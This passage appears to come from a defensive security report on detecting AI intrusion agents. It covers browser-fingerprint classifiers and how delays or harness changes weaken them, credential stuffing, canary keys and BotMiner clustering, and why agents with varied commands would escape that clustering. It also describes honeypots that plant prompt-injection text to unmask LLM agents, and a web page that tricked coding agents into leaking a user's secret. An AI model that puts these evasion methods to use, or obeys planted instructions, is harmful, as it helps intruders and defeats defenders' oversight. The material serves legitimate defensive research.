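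Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the accuracy. Prompts that prescribed a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. An agent's operator would therefore benefit only until the website retrained its classifier on labelled examples of the new behavior.

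Changing the harness was a much bigger obstacle. In a test with six models, the researchers trained the classifier on one of two harnesses, Browser Use or Midscene.js, and tested it on the other. F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would give about 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also did badly when tested on a different website from the one it was trained on, scoring 26% to 30% for all 14 models. It had learned how each model behaves in a particular harness on a particular site.

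The classifier also needed a long visit. Its average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The researchers assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, and included no people or ordinary bots. For most models missing from the training data, the classifier could distinguish them from known models better than chance, but often only modestly.

### Where an intruder would meet these checks

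The agents in all four studies did harmless tasks, mostly at default settings. Even when Fayolle and colleagues allowed agents to evade detection, the task was to publish a post. An intruder who first tests a setup against detection tools could remove the simplest signs, such as a headless browser or a pointer that jumps between buttons. The high accuracy figures therefore apply to agents that aren't trying hard to hide.

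Most intrusion work also takes place where these checks cannot run. A script that reads navigator.webdriver does nothing when curl downloads the page, because curl doesn't run JavaScript. SSH sessions and calls to a cloud provider's API don't involve a web page. The service the Kimi-K3 agent attacked was meant for programs, so a CAPTCHA there would have locked out its legitimate users.

On ordinary websites, a challenge can force an agent to switch from command-line tools to a browser, where the site can observe much more. Curl failed reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Anubis and Turnstile. After passing a challenge in the browser, the agent might copy the cookie that proves it passed and return to curl. The site could detect this by checking whether later requests have the same TLS fingerprint as the browser that solved the challenge.

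Login pages and administration consoles are the most promising places for browser checks. A console may have only a few dozen users, whose devices the company knows. If an administrator's account is used from a browser with a different screen and time zone, and the typing is different too, the defender has reason to suspect that someone else is using the account. An intruder who controls the administrator's own browser would pass the device check, but their typing and mouse activity might still differ from the administrator's.

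Detecting an agent on a public website is weak evidence of an attack, since customers also use agents to shop and book flights. Signed requests could help sites tell harmless agents from possible attackers. ChatGPT Agent already attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a site can verify its identity and examine unsigned agents more closely. But Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part in the signing scheme, so many harmless visitors would still be unsigned.

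Harmless agents may also become harder to recognise, because hostile websites can use the same fingerprints to target them. Zychlinski built a page that showed people ordinary documentation but asked agents for a secret stored on the user's machine. The attack worked with all three models tested in Cursor, a coding tool. Zychlinski recommends that developers randomise their agents' fingerprints to avoid such traps. If they succeed, website owners will lose some of the signals that worked in these studies, even if no attacker tries to remove them.

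## Detecting credential stuffing and password guessing

A login page can record which account each visitor tried and whether the password was right, information that the browser checks lack. This helps defenders detect mass attacks, because an attacker who works through a list of other people's passwords gets most of them wrong.

### How a stuffing campaign runs

The most detailed public picture of these campaigns comes from Islam, Bohuk and colleagues (2023), in *Araña*. They studied more than 34 million login requests, covering seven months at one large university and three months at another. A campaign usually goes like this:

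1. The attacker gets a list of leaked usernames and passwords. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, mention one collection of 2.2 billion. They also cite a finding that 6.9% of leaked credentials still work.
2. Some attackers keep only the usernames that probably exist at the target. At the first university, at least three quarters of the requests in every campaign named a real account. At the second, two careless campaigns sent about 200,000 requests, and only 286 named a real account.
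3. The attacker rents proxies or uses a botnet, so that the requests come from many addresses.
4. A script or a ready-made tool such as SentryMBA submits each pair, usually once.
5. The attacker keeps the pairs that worked and uses or sells the accounts.

Islam and colleagues found 29 clusters of attack traffic, and 21 of them fit this description. Those 21 averaged between 1 and 1.6 passwords per account, and in 14 of them, more than half of the passwords appeared in known leaks. Even in the most successful cluster, 84% of requests failed. The IP addresses within a cluster tended to share traits such as User-Agent, internet provider and pace of requests.

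The other eight clusters tried about 25 or more passwords on each account, mostly very common ones. The two largest targeted 127 accounts and got into two. In a third method, password spraying, the attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Sites can make spraying less effective by refusing common passwords, but *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) found that only about 12% of sites use a blocklist.

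### Limits per address and per account

The simplest defenses limit how many logins an IP address may attempt, or how many failures an account may have before it locks. A campaign can get around both by spreading out its attempts. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 leaked username-password pairs, each for a different account, and tries them from 10,000 addresses in one day. Suppose also that 1% of the pairs work, and that the site normally gets a million login attempts a day, of which 8% fail.

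attempts per address = 100,000 / 10,000 = 10

attempts per account = 1

failures on a normal day = 80,000 / 1,000,000 = 8%

failures during the attack = (80,000 + 99,000) / 1,100,000 = 16.3%

Each address makes one attempt every 2.4 hours, so a limit of 20 failures an hour never triggers. A rule that locks an account after five failures never triggers either. But the site-wide failure ratio doubles, which a defender would notice.

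The ratio doesn't show which attempts belong to the attack, or which 1,000 of the day's 921,000 successful logins were the attacker's. If the attacker spread the same campaign over 50 days, it would add only 2,000 attempts a day and raise the ratio to 8.2%, which could pass for normal variation. The attack on 23andMe lasted longer than 50 days.

Judging each address by its failure ratio works better than counting its attempts. With the settings used for scanners, a threshold random walk applied to each address's first attempt on each account would raise an alarm after four straight failures. To avoid the alarm, the attacker could make only three attempts per address and would need about 33,000 addresses instead of 10,000. That costs more, but residential proxy services make it feasible.

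The university records contain real cases of both kinds of evasion. In one campaign, 843 addresses sent 10,535 requests over 23 hours, about 12 each, and got into 258 accounts. In another, a single address sent one request a minute on 15 days and got into 501 accounts. Both universities temporarily locked accounts after too many failures, but no attack in the study hit any account fast enough to trigger the lock.

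Most attacks at the second university also went through an old email login method that supported neither rate limits nor two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone. Many sites' main login pages lack rate limits too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* tested 18,000 sites and found limits on only about 25% to 30%.

### Grouping attempts into campaigns

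Araña, the system that Islam and colleagues built, looks for addresses that behave alike. It works in four stages:

1. It groups all requests from one address on one day into a "login set".
2. It keeps sets with many requests and a high failure rate. At the first university, this meant at least ten requests with more than 77% failing. It then drops harmless sources such as email programs that keep resending an outdated password.
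3. It measures how different any two sets are on 16 features, including the address, User-Agent, timing, failure rate and share of leaked passwords, and merges similar sets into clusters.
4. An analyst examines the most suspicious clusters.

For numerical features, the difference between two values x and y is |x − y| / (x + y). Two addresses that sent 12 and 13 requests differ by 1/25, or 0.04, while addresses that sent 12 and 1,000 differ by 0.98. For network addresses, the system first checks for an exact match, then for the same small block of addresses, then for the same provider, so two machines in one data center count as fairly close.

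At the second university, the filter reduced about 228,000 login sets to 6,408, which formed 640 clusters. The researchers examined the largest clusters and those that tried the most passwords per account, and classed 20 as attacks, which had compromised 1,116 accounts. By the paper's overall count, the security staff had already flagged only six of those accounts, although its descriptions of individual attacks give higher numbers. The staff later confirmed 373 of the first 823 accounts the researchers reported, but their logs were too sparse to settle the rest. At the first university, the staff already knew about 37 of the 41 compromised accounts.

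The study's false positive rate is unknown because nobody knew for certain which logins were hostile. Reports of compromised accounts didn't identify the attacker's login. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on those reports, only 13% of the best classifier's alarms were correct.

Araña also analysed old records, and it examines only login sets of a minimum size or larger. In the worked example, each address makes ten attempts in a day, which just meets the minimum. If the attacker spread those attempts evenly over two days, each set would have five, and the filter would discard them all before clustering began.

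### Scoring the risk of a single login

Clustering can find a campaign after the fact, but a site has to decide whether to admit someone with the right password at once. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, tested a way to do this on LinkedIn's records. Their score multiplies one term for each trait of the login, such as its address or User-Agent:

term = P(attack | value) × P(value on the whole site) / P(value in this user's past logins)

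The first factor is the value's reputation, meaning how often it is associated with abuse. The other two form a ratio, which is how common the value is across all logins to the site divided by how likely it is for this user. Suppose 2% of all logins come through a certain internet provider. For someone who uses that provider half the time, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. For someone who has never used it, the system might estimate a probability of 0.001, which makes the ratio 20. With the same reputation, the login is 500 times as suspicious for the second person.

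The system can't assign zero probability to a value it has never seen, because it would then have to divide by zero. For a new address, it estimates the probability from the user's history with that provider, then with the country. The full score also accounts for how likely attackers are to target the account and how often its owner logs in.

The researchers built user histories from the second half of 2014 and tested the system on logins from the first half of 2015. The test data had about 300,000 legitimate logins, one botnet attack and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had found to be compromised. They also simulated four attackers who already had the right passwords. The table gives the share of attacks detected when the system flags 10% of legitimate logins:

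| Attack | Full system | Without reputation data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: Python script at a hosting company | 99% or more | 99% |
| Simulated: botnet with random User-Agents | 99% | 97% |
| Simulated: addresses in the victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Simulated: victim's country and exact User-Agent | 74% | 19% |
| Real botnet attack | 95% | 99% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% | 60% |

A much simpler rule, which flags any login from a country new to the user, caught 99% of the real botnet attack and flagged only 3.7% of legitimate logins. But it caught only 6.7% of the compromised accounts, partly because LinkedIn already used a country check and these attackers got past it. The scoring system is therefore most useful against careful attackers.

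A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking people. On a site with a million legitimate logins and 1,000 takeovers, the system would flag 100,000 legitimate logins and about 770 takeovers. The rate is workable because a flagged user only has to enter a code sent by text message or email. Freeman and colleagues also considered a CAPTCHA for this step but noted that it stops only bots. Some agents can now solve CAPTCHAs, so the code is safer unless the agent can also read the victim's email.

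### Checking for passwords that have leaked

A site can also make leaked passwords useless to attackers by getting people to change them. Thomas and colleagues, mostly at Google, released a Chrome extension that compared each login with more than 4 billion leaked username and password pairs.

The check must not reveal the password to the service that runs it. In the simple method used by Have I Been Pwned, the user's software hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns every leaked hash that starts with those characters, and the software looks for a match on the user's machine. Google's protocol hides more from both sides and checks the exact username and password pair, so it doesn't warn someone just because a stranger's identical password leaked.

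Between February 5 and March 4, 2019, nearly 670,000 people used the extension for over 21 million logins, and 1.5% of those logins used a leaked username and password. The share was 0.2% to 0.3% on financial and government sites but 3.6% to 6.3% on video streaming and adult sites. People changed their password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones.

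A leaked username and password pair is a good reason to ask for a new password, but it is poor evidence of an attack. At the 1.5% rate, about 15,000 of a site's million legitimate logins would match a leak. The check is more informative for groups of logins. In one small campaign that Islam and colleagues found, 78% of the submitted pairs were in known leaks.

Matching exact username and password pairs fails when the attacker has a list that the defender lacks. In the 843-address campaign, almost none of the pairs matched, although 66% of the passwords had leaked with some username. Checking passwords alone would have caught more of that campaign, but would also have produced the extra warnings that Google's design avoids.

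### Agents and mass login attempts in 2026

An agent that runs a stuffing campaign can read error messages, slow down and change addresses, but it still has to try each leaked username and password to learn whether they work. Logins fail because many of the leaked credentials are wrong, so tests that count failures should work whether a script or a model runs the campaign. An agent might evade clustering more easily if it gave each address a different client and pace.

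The clearest report of an agent in a mass login attack is Rojas (2026), *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*. Rojas writes that Microsoft attributed the attack to a China-linked group that used ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI agents. The attack lasted four days in October and reached 2,900 attempts a minute. The headline describes the tenants (each one organisation's separate part of the service) as "hit", but the article's summary uses "breach", so it's uncertain how many the attackers got into. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also describes attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks for intrusions at machine speed.

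If the attempts were evenly spread, each tenant would have received about 1.3 a minute. A large organisation might overlook that, but Microsoft could see all 2,900. So the volume tests still apply to an agent, though they work best for whoever runs the login service. The counts alone would not have shown that an agent was involved.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* describes an attacker who tried commonly reused credentials on exposed management pages and compromised over 600 firewalls in early 2026. The attacker used commercial AI services in every phase, but this could mean a person wrote scripts with AI help rather than an AI agent running the attack.

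Credential stuffing can look like traffic from an AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a credential stuffing operation used the name of a popular AI agent to make 414,210 visits to an online marketplace in one October week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, so a simple failure ratio would have exposed the operation.

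Pogorelec also describes the opposite case, in which a genuine consumer agent logged in to a telecom company's site, passed its two-factor checks and looked at customers' bills while identifying itself as a desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours. That pattern suggests one operator updating many browsers at once. Defenders could look for the same pattern in a stuffing campaign, but here the agent was working for the customers.

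This overlap makes some large figures hard to interpret. Pogorelec reports that a consumer brand blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and that 82% of them scored too low to trigger ordinary bot detection. The security vendor Cequence calls the traffic a coordinated attack by AI agents and automation tools, but also says that it came partly from real customers' AI assistants and home automation systems, so the figure isn't a count of AI intrusion agents.

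There is more evidence of agents stealing credentials than of agents stuffing them. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one such campaign, which Google investigated. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers another that lasted ten days. An attacker who steals credentials directly from the owner's systems has much less need to guess passwords.

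### When an agent has a working key

Suppose an AI intrusion agent reads a settings file on a server, finds a cloud key that works and uses it once. The tests that expose the 100,000-pair campaign then have nothing to count:

| Test | 100,000 leaked pairs | One working key |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per address | 10 | 1 |
| Failures per account | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Site-wide failure ratio | Rises from 8% to 16.3% | Unchanged |
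| Match with known leaks | Likely for many pairs | None, unless the key has also leaked elsewhere |
| Clustering | Up to 10,000 similar sources | Nothing to group |

The defender can still check where a key is used. A key that has only been used from one data center should raise an alert when it appears at a new provider. But the agent can avoid this by using the key from the server where it found it. Traffic in the six-hour campaign came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. An agent on an employee's laptop could match both the employee's address and browser, and so imitate the employee better than even the most skilled attacker that Freeman and colleagues simulated.

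Defenders can next check what the user does first. If a backup program's key normally writes to the same storage area every night, suddenly using it to list other users or start new servers is suspicious, even if every request succeeds. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker, not necessarily an AI agent, who used one leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud. That would be a very unusual first action for most keys.

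This check should work best for keys that belong to programs, which repeat themselves more than people do. It works poorly for an administrator's key, since administrators have many reasons to list users and start servers. Detection is harder on consumer sites. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) counted an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to compromise accounts after login. HUMAN Security also acknowledges that an agent rushing through a checkout could be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud operation.

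### Canary credentials

A defender can plant a canary credential where an intruder would look for credentials. No legitimate program needs it, so the defender can detect a single use without judging whether it looks normal, and the base rate problem nearly disappears. Even a request that only looks up the credential's owner will raise an alarm, provided the service logs it.

If each location holds a different key, the defender can also identify which file the intruder read, then isolate that machine and replace the real keys stored on it. A canary password for an invented user works similarly, since any attempt to log in under that name triggers an alarm.

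An agent that finds several keys may not try the canary. If a file holds four real keys and one canary, and the agent picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is 1 in 5. If it tries two keys, the chance is 2 in 5, and if it tries all five, it will trigger the alarm. The agent could also skip keys that seem too easy to find, but it would then miss some real ones.

The defender's own tools can cause false alarms, since some programs that search for exposed keys also test whether the keys work. Even a genuine alarm doesn't show what kind of intruder set it off. The script that posed as GrokBot tried its stolen canary keys within ten seconds, and an agent could be just as quick.

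## Detecting botnets by what infected machines do in common

Araña finds stuffing campaigns by grouping addresses that behave alike, and botnet detection does the same for machines inside the defender's own network. Machines that run the same program under the same controller tend to act alike. Every device in the original Mirai botnet tried the same 64 logins and put the same mark in its probes. One office computer that contacts an unfamiliar server every five minutes may only be checking for updates. If four computers do this and all start scanning port 445 (Windows file sharing) on the same afternoon, they probably share a controller, even though no single connection proves it.

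### BotHunter: comparing a machine with a typical infection

In *BotHunter* (2007), Gu, Porras and colleagues describe a system that watches traffic at the edge of a network and collects warnings about each internal machine. It looks for five events, which usually happen in this order:

1. An outside machine scans the internal one.
2. An outside machine sends it an exploit, which is data that takes advantage of a software flaw.
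3. The internal machine downloads a program.
4. It contacts a control server.
5. It scans outside machines for new victims.

The warnings come from Snort, which uses 1,383 malware rules and two add-ons, one that detects scans and one that flags incoming requests with an unusual mix of bytes. Sensors miss some events, and a laptop may already be infected when its owner connects it, so BotHunter doesn't require all five events or a strict order. It reports a machine that shows, within a set time, either an incoming exploit and one outgoing sign (events 3 to 5) or two different outgoing signs.

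The researchers turned these conditions into weights. An incoming scan counts for 0.09, an exploit that matches a Snort rule for 0.28, an unusual mix of bytes for 0.09 and each outgoing sign for 0.34. In their table of possible combinations, nearly all infections scored above 0.65 and nearly all harmless combinations below 0.6. Two outgoing signs reach 0.69, but all the incoming warnings together reach only 0.47, so the constant probes that every network receives from outsiders can't raise an alarm on their own.

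BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 infections (95.1%) on a network of honeypots over three weeks. Corrupted recordings caused most of the misses. The infections weren't very varied, since all of them came in through the same two Windows ports.

On a Georgia Tech campus network, the sensors produced over 2.5 million warnings in four months, from which BotHunter made 98 reports, less than one a day. The researchers lacked the recordings to check many of these reports, so they treated 98 as an upper limit on false alarms. In a laboratory with about 130 active addresses, BotHunter made one report in ten days. It was a false alarm, caused by a large file transfer that happened to contain bytes matching an exploit rule, combined with a download of a Windows program.

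With a four-minute window, BotHunter split one slow infection into two reports. A bot that stays dormant long enough after the break-in could avoid a report altogether.

### BotMiner: comparing machines with each other

BotHunter needs to know in advance how an infection proceeds. A year later, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, in *BotMiner*, dropped that requirement. They assumed only that the bots in a botnet communicate alike and attack alike. BotMiner works in five steps:

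1. It records completed connections from internal machines to outside servers, leaving out those to the most popular websites.
2. It combines each machine's connections to the same server and port over a day. It then describes them by four distributions: connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Each distribution has 13 ranges, which gives 52 numbers in all.
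3. It clusters machines whose numbers are similar. Two bots can end up in the same cluster even if they use different control servers.
4. Separately, it uses Snort to log scanning, spam, program downloads and exploit attempts. It clusters machines by type of activity and by details such as the port they scan, and discards any cluster with only one machine.
5. It gives each machine a score based on how far its activity clusters overlap with its communication clusters.

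The overlap between two clusters is:

overlap = machines in both clusters / machines in either cluster

The score adds up these overlaps and the overlaps between activity clusters of different types, so machines that scan together and send spam together score higher. In the published version, every machine that scores above zero becomes a candidate. BotMiner then groups candidates that share activity clusters and at least one communication cluster.

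Suppose an office has six machines:

| Machine | Communication | Suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (infected) | Short messages to a control server every five minutes | Scanning port 445 |
| D | Short messages to a weather service every five minutes | None |
| E (IT administrator) | Web browsing | Scanning port 445 |
| F | Web browsing | None |

The communication clusters are {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, and the only activity cluster is {A, B, C, E}. The scores are:

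A, B and C: 3 machines in both / 5 in either = 0.6

E: 1 machine in both / 5 in either = 0.2

D and F: 0, because they are in no activity cluster

E is still a candidate at 0.2, but it shares no communication cluster with the others, so BotMiner groups only A, B and C. The communication cluster alone would also have included the weather program, and the activity cluster alone the administrator.

The researchers tested BotMiner on ten days of campus traffic from late 2007, which they believed to be clean. They also mixed recordings of eight botnets into one of those days. BotMiner detected all eight botnets, finding every bot in six of them, three of four in another and 258 of 259 in the last. On the clean traffic, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 1% of active machines a day, or 37 in total. Many of these had downloaded programs from less popular websites.

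The detection rates come from favorable conditions. Five of the botnets were laboratory setups with four bots each. The recording of the 259-bot network contained only control traffic, so the researchers assumed that BotMiner would also have detected and clustered its scanning.

### Regular check-ins and jitter

A bot has to contact its controller for orders, and many do so at regular intervals. A defender can look for this regularity even when only one machine is infected and the traffic is encrypted. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, explains how one tool, RITA, does it. For each pair of machine and server, RITA takes the gaps between connections and calculates two measures. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a gap from the median gap. The skewness shows whether the gaps spread evenly on both sides of the median:

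skewness = (lower quartile + upper quartile − 2 × median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

The invented gaps below show how the measures behave, though a real calculation needs many more connections.

| Source | Gaps in seconds | Median absolute deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 54, 57, 60, 63, 66 | 3 | 0 |
| Same bot with more jitter | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 15 | 0 |
| Person browsing | 2, 5, 30, 200, 900 | 28 | 0.74 |

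RITA combines the measures into a score from 0 to 1, and regular gaps score high. Attackers add jitter, a random variation in the gaps, to lower the score. In the table, jitter makes the deviation five times as large but leaves the skewness at zero. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) notes that jitter makes the gaps less regular but doesn't eliminate the regularity, and recommends studying the whole distribution of gaps.

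Comparing machines also helps detect bots that randomize their timing. In one of BotMiner's test botnets, the four bots waited a random time of up to ten minutes before each visit to the control server. BotMiner still found all four, probably because bots that follow the same random rule produce similar distributions of traffic over a day. Flagging machines for regular timing alone causes false alarms, since update checkers and monitoring programs also check in on a schedule.

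An attacker can hide check-ins more thoroughly by sending them through a popular web service, as the intruder in the Hugging Face case did. BotMiner would discard this traffic before clustering because it filters out connections to a list of popular sites. Gu and colleagues point out that if the popular site only tells bots where to find another server, their connections to that server remain visible. The defender can stop using the list, but must then process far more traffic, including employees' ordinary visits to the same service.

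### Generated domain names

If bots find their controller through one fixed domain name, a defender can cut them off by blocking it. Some botnets therefore generate new names every day. The bots and their controller run the same algorithm on the same input, such as the date, and get the same list of perhaps 1,000 meaningless names. The attacker registers one of them, and the bots try names until one works. Since any name on the list could be the one registered, the defender has to block them all.

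This method causes many failed DNS lookups, since a bot that tries 1,000 names in random order will look up about 500 that don't exist before it finds the right one. Detectors can count these failures much as they count failed connections, and can flag names with unlikely combinations of letters. Similarity between machines also helps, because typing mistakes wouldn't lead three machines to look up the same 40 nonsense names on one morning. Analysts who have a copy of the malware can also run its algorithm to find tomorrow's names and block them in advance.

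An attacker can make the names look normal by building them from dictionary words, or reduce the failures by generating fewer names. Bots that get their orders through a popular web service don't need generated names, so they produce no such failures.

### Replacing the bots with agents

Now suppose A, B and C each run an AI intrusion agent. All three agents use the same harness and model service, but each chooses its own commands. The agent on A scans port 445, and the agent on B downloads a program. The agent on C uses a stolen key to copy files to a cloud storage account, and none of the Snort rules flags the copying. D now belongs to a developer who uses the same harness to write code, and E and F are unchanged.

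The communication clusters are still {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, provided that the harness's traffic looks similar whatever the agent is doing. The activity clustering falls apart. BotMiner discards B's download because no other machine did the same, and C has no logged activity. This leaves only {A, E}:

A: 1 machine in both / 5 in either = 0.2

E: 1 machine in both / 3 in either = 0.33

B, C, D and F: 0

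The administrator now scores higher than the one infected machine that is still a candidate. The two share no communication cluster, so BotMiner reports no botnet. The remaining communication cluster is hard to use by itself because it includes the developer, and in a company where many employees use that harness, most of the cluster's members would be harmless.

This result follows from BotMiner's rules and hasn't been tested with real agents. It also assumes the harness runs on the infected machines. If the harness runs on the attacker's computer and opens SSH sessions into the network, BotMiner ignores those sessions because it keeps only connections that start inside it.

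Gu and colleagues knew that a controller could give each bot different orders, but they left this case out of their definition of a botnet. They thought it unlikely in practice because it would mean extra work for the attacker. A language model can do that work, so their argument is weaker now than it was in 2008.

### How much agents' commands vary

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* gives direct evidence that command sequences vary, though not from agents inside one company's network. The study ran each model 100 times, for 400 runs in total, with the same harness, prompt and target. It labelled each step by phase, such as reconnaissance or an attack on SSH. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different phase sequences, Qwen2.5-Coder 69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48.

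*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why a model rarely repeats a run exactly. If it repeats any given decision with probability at most p, two runs of L decisions match completely with probability at most p to the power L. With p = 0.9, that limit is 7% for 25 decisions and 0.5% for 50.

However, a clustering system doesn't need exact repeats, and the agents' early steps were more alike. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file transfer service first in 82% of its runs, and its runs diverged widely only from about the fourth step. Claude Sonnet 4's successful runs followed nearly the same path for nine steps, even though the study ran it with a higher randomness setting than the other models. Clustering by first actions might therefore still catch several agents with the same instructions and similar targets. But the study's prompt listed the phases of the attack, which probably made the runs more alike.

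The harness also affects how much runs vary. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compared Claude Code with CheckMate, a system that adds a conventional planning program to the model. Over three runs of each task, the standard deviation of the running time was 9% of the mean for CheckMate and 33% for Claude Code. The comparison covered time and cost, not commands, but it suggests that attackers who use a rigid harness will behave more similarly from run to run, giving defenders more shared behavior to detect.

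### What a shared harness leaves in the traffic

Some experiments support the assumption that the communication cluster survives. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave distinctive patterns in their encrypted traffic with users. The paper's method, AgentPrint, identified the agent behind the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Pasquini and colleagues could recognise harnesses by their time limits and by how they schedule tool calls, neither of which depends on the command the model chooses.

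Traffic also varies with the task, so clustering might separate an agent that scans from one that copies files, even if they share a harness. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between teams of agents and their model service. The pattern of coordination alone, without packet sizes, identified the team's task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With all the traffic features, accuracy was about 85%.

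None of these experiments tested whether intrusion agents with different tasks would fall into one BotMiner cluster, so that part of the example remains an inference. The observers were also close to the agent, and the company under attack has a similar view only if the harness runs on one of its own machines.

Check-in detectors are no better tested. Sohail's simulated agent traffic scored zero in RITA, but so did the simulated malware, because the one-minute runs contained too few connections.

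### Whether the order of steps persists

An intruder has to get into a machine before using it to attack others, and has to find data before copying it out. These constraints come from the goal, so they should apply whether a script, a person or a model chooses the commands. BotHunter's approach should therefore carry over to AI agents better than BotMiner's activity clustering, and it also works when only one machine is infected.

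This is also mostly inference. The 400-run study can't confirm it, because its prompt gave the order of the phases and its harness told models to move on when they stalled. Balassone and colleagues' agent always began by scanning, but that supports only the start of the sequence.

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It recorded 3,114 agent runs on five types of task, one of which was cybersecurity misuse. It then labelled the steps in each run and compared their real order with random reorderings. With the steps in their real order, tasks of the same type stood out from other types by 5 to 6 percentage points more on the study's measures than with the steps shuffled. The order therefore carries some information about the goal, but the effect is small and the comparison covered all five types, not attacks in particular.

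The same study shows which steps a network sensor is likely to miss. It tested 13 traffic classifiers on 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but labeling every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. Seven missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four caught nearly all the attacks on a web application but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). Writing malicious code looks much like ordinary programming and doesn't produce the distinctive traffic that scanning and exploitation do.

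BotHunter's list of events would also need updating. An agent that logs in with a stolen key doesn't need an exploit, and if it uses the curl and SSH already on the machine, it may not download anything. It may also have no reason to scan the internet for more victims. BotHunter might then detect only the contact with a controller, which scores 0.34, about half the score required for a report.

A sequence better suited to such an agent might start with a login from a new location, followed by access to files that hold credentials, first contacts with other internal machines and a large upload. Several of these events never cross the edge of the network, so the defender would need login records and logs from the machines themselves. The defender would also have to keep these records longer than BotHunter's few minutes, since an agent can wait between steps. A match would be evidence of an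 intrusion by either an agent or a person.

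## Honeypot tests that separate scripts, people and language models

An intruder's logged steps often look the same whether a person or an agent took them. In a honeypot, the defender writes everything the visitor reads, so they can plant text that a script would ignore but a language model might act on, then watch what the visitor does next.

### What honeypots taught about older bots

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, trace honeypots back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Cowrie, a common modern honeypot, is an open-source program that imitates a Linux machine reachable over SSH or Telnet. It lets visitors in with a weak password, shows them a fake file system, gives prepared answers to common commands and records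 everything they type.

Most visitors to public honeypots are simple scripts. A typical one logs in, sends a fixed list of commands and disconnects when the list ends. The replies don't change which commands it sends, though a failed step may end the visit early. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, describes a three-week deployment that shows this effect. Excluding visits that only scanned, sessions averaged 2.96 commands on Cowrie and 5.83 on the best decoy that used a language model to write its replies, probably because more of the attackers' commands appeared to work.

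People pause to read, make typos and change their plans when something fails. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstrMD, 2026) describes frustrated attackers typing by hand, with typos, to find out why their commands don't work on an imitation router. Before language models, a visitor who reacted to the output was therefore probably a person, and one who sent commands at machine speed was probably a script, but an AI agent reacts to the output and also sends commands at machine speed.

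### A test of reading and speed

Two questions can separate the three kinds of visitor, at least in principle:

| Visitor | Acts on planted text? | Replies within a second or two? |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Yes |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| Language model | Often | Yes |

Neither question is enough alone, because speed doesn't distinguish an agent from a script, and a curious person may follow a strange instruction to see what happens.

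Two research groups proposed planting instructions in honeypots in late 2024, according to Pasquini and colleagues. Their own group wanted attacking agents to sabotage themselves. The other, at Palisade Research, wanted agents to reveal themselves, and put its decoys on the public internet. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe how the Palisade test works:

1. The visitor logs in to a modified copy of Cowrie. The researchers gave it a vulnerable version of SSH and changed its default users and outputs, so that it looked less like a standard decoy.
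2. The visitor comes across planted text in the login banner, in some files or in the output of ordinary commands such as uname, which prints details of the operating system. One message, addressed to a language model, requests the made-up command "cat8193" before any other work. Another explains that the command needs a key, which is the name of the first US president.
3. If the visitor complies, the decoy requests more, such as a poem about the visitor's original purpose on the server. A model that answers may reveal its operator's instructions.
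4. The system measures how long the visitor takes to reply. A visitor who follows the planted text is a "potential" agent, and one who also replies fast enough is a "confirmed" agent.

The question about the president makes the test stricter. A crude script might copy any command it finds in the output, but adding "Washington" requires understanding the question.

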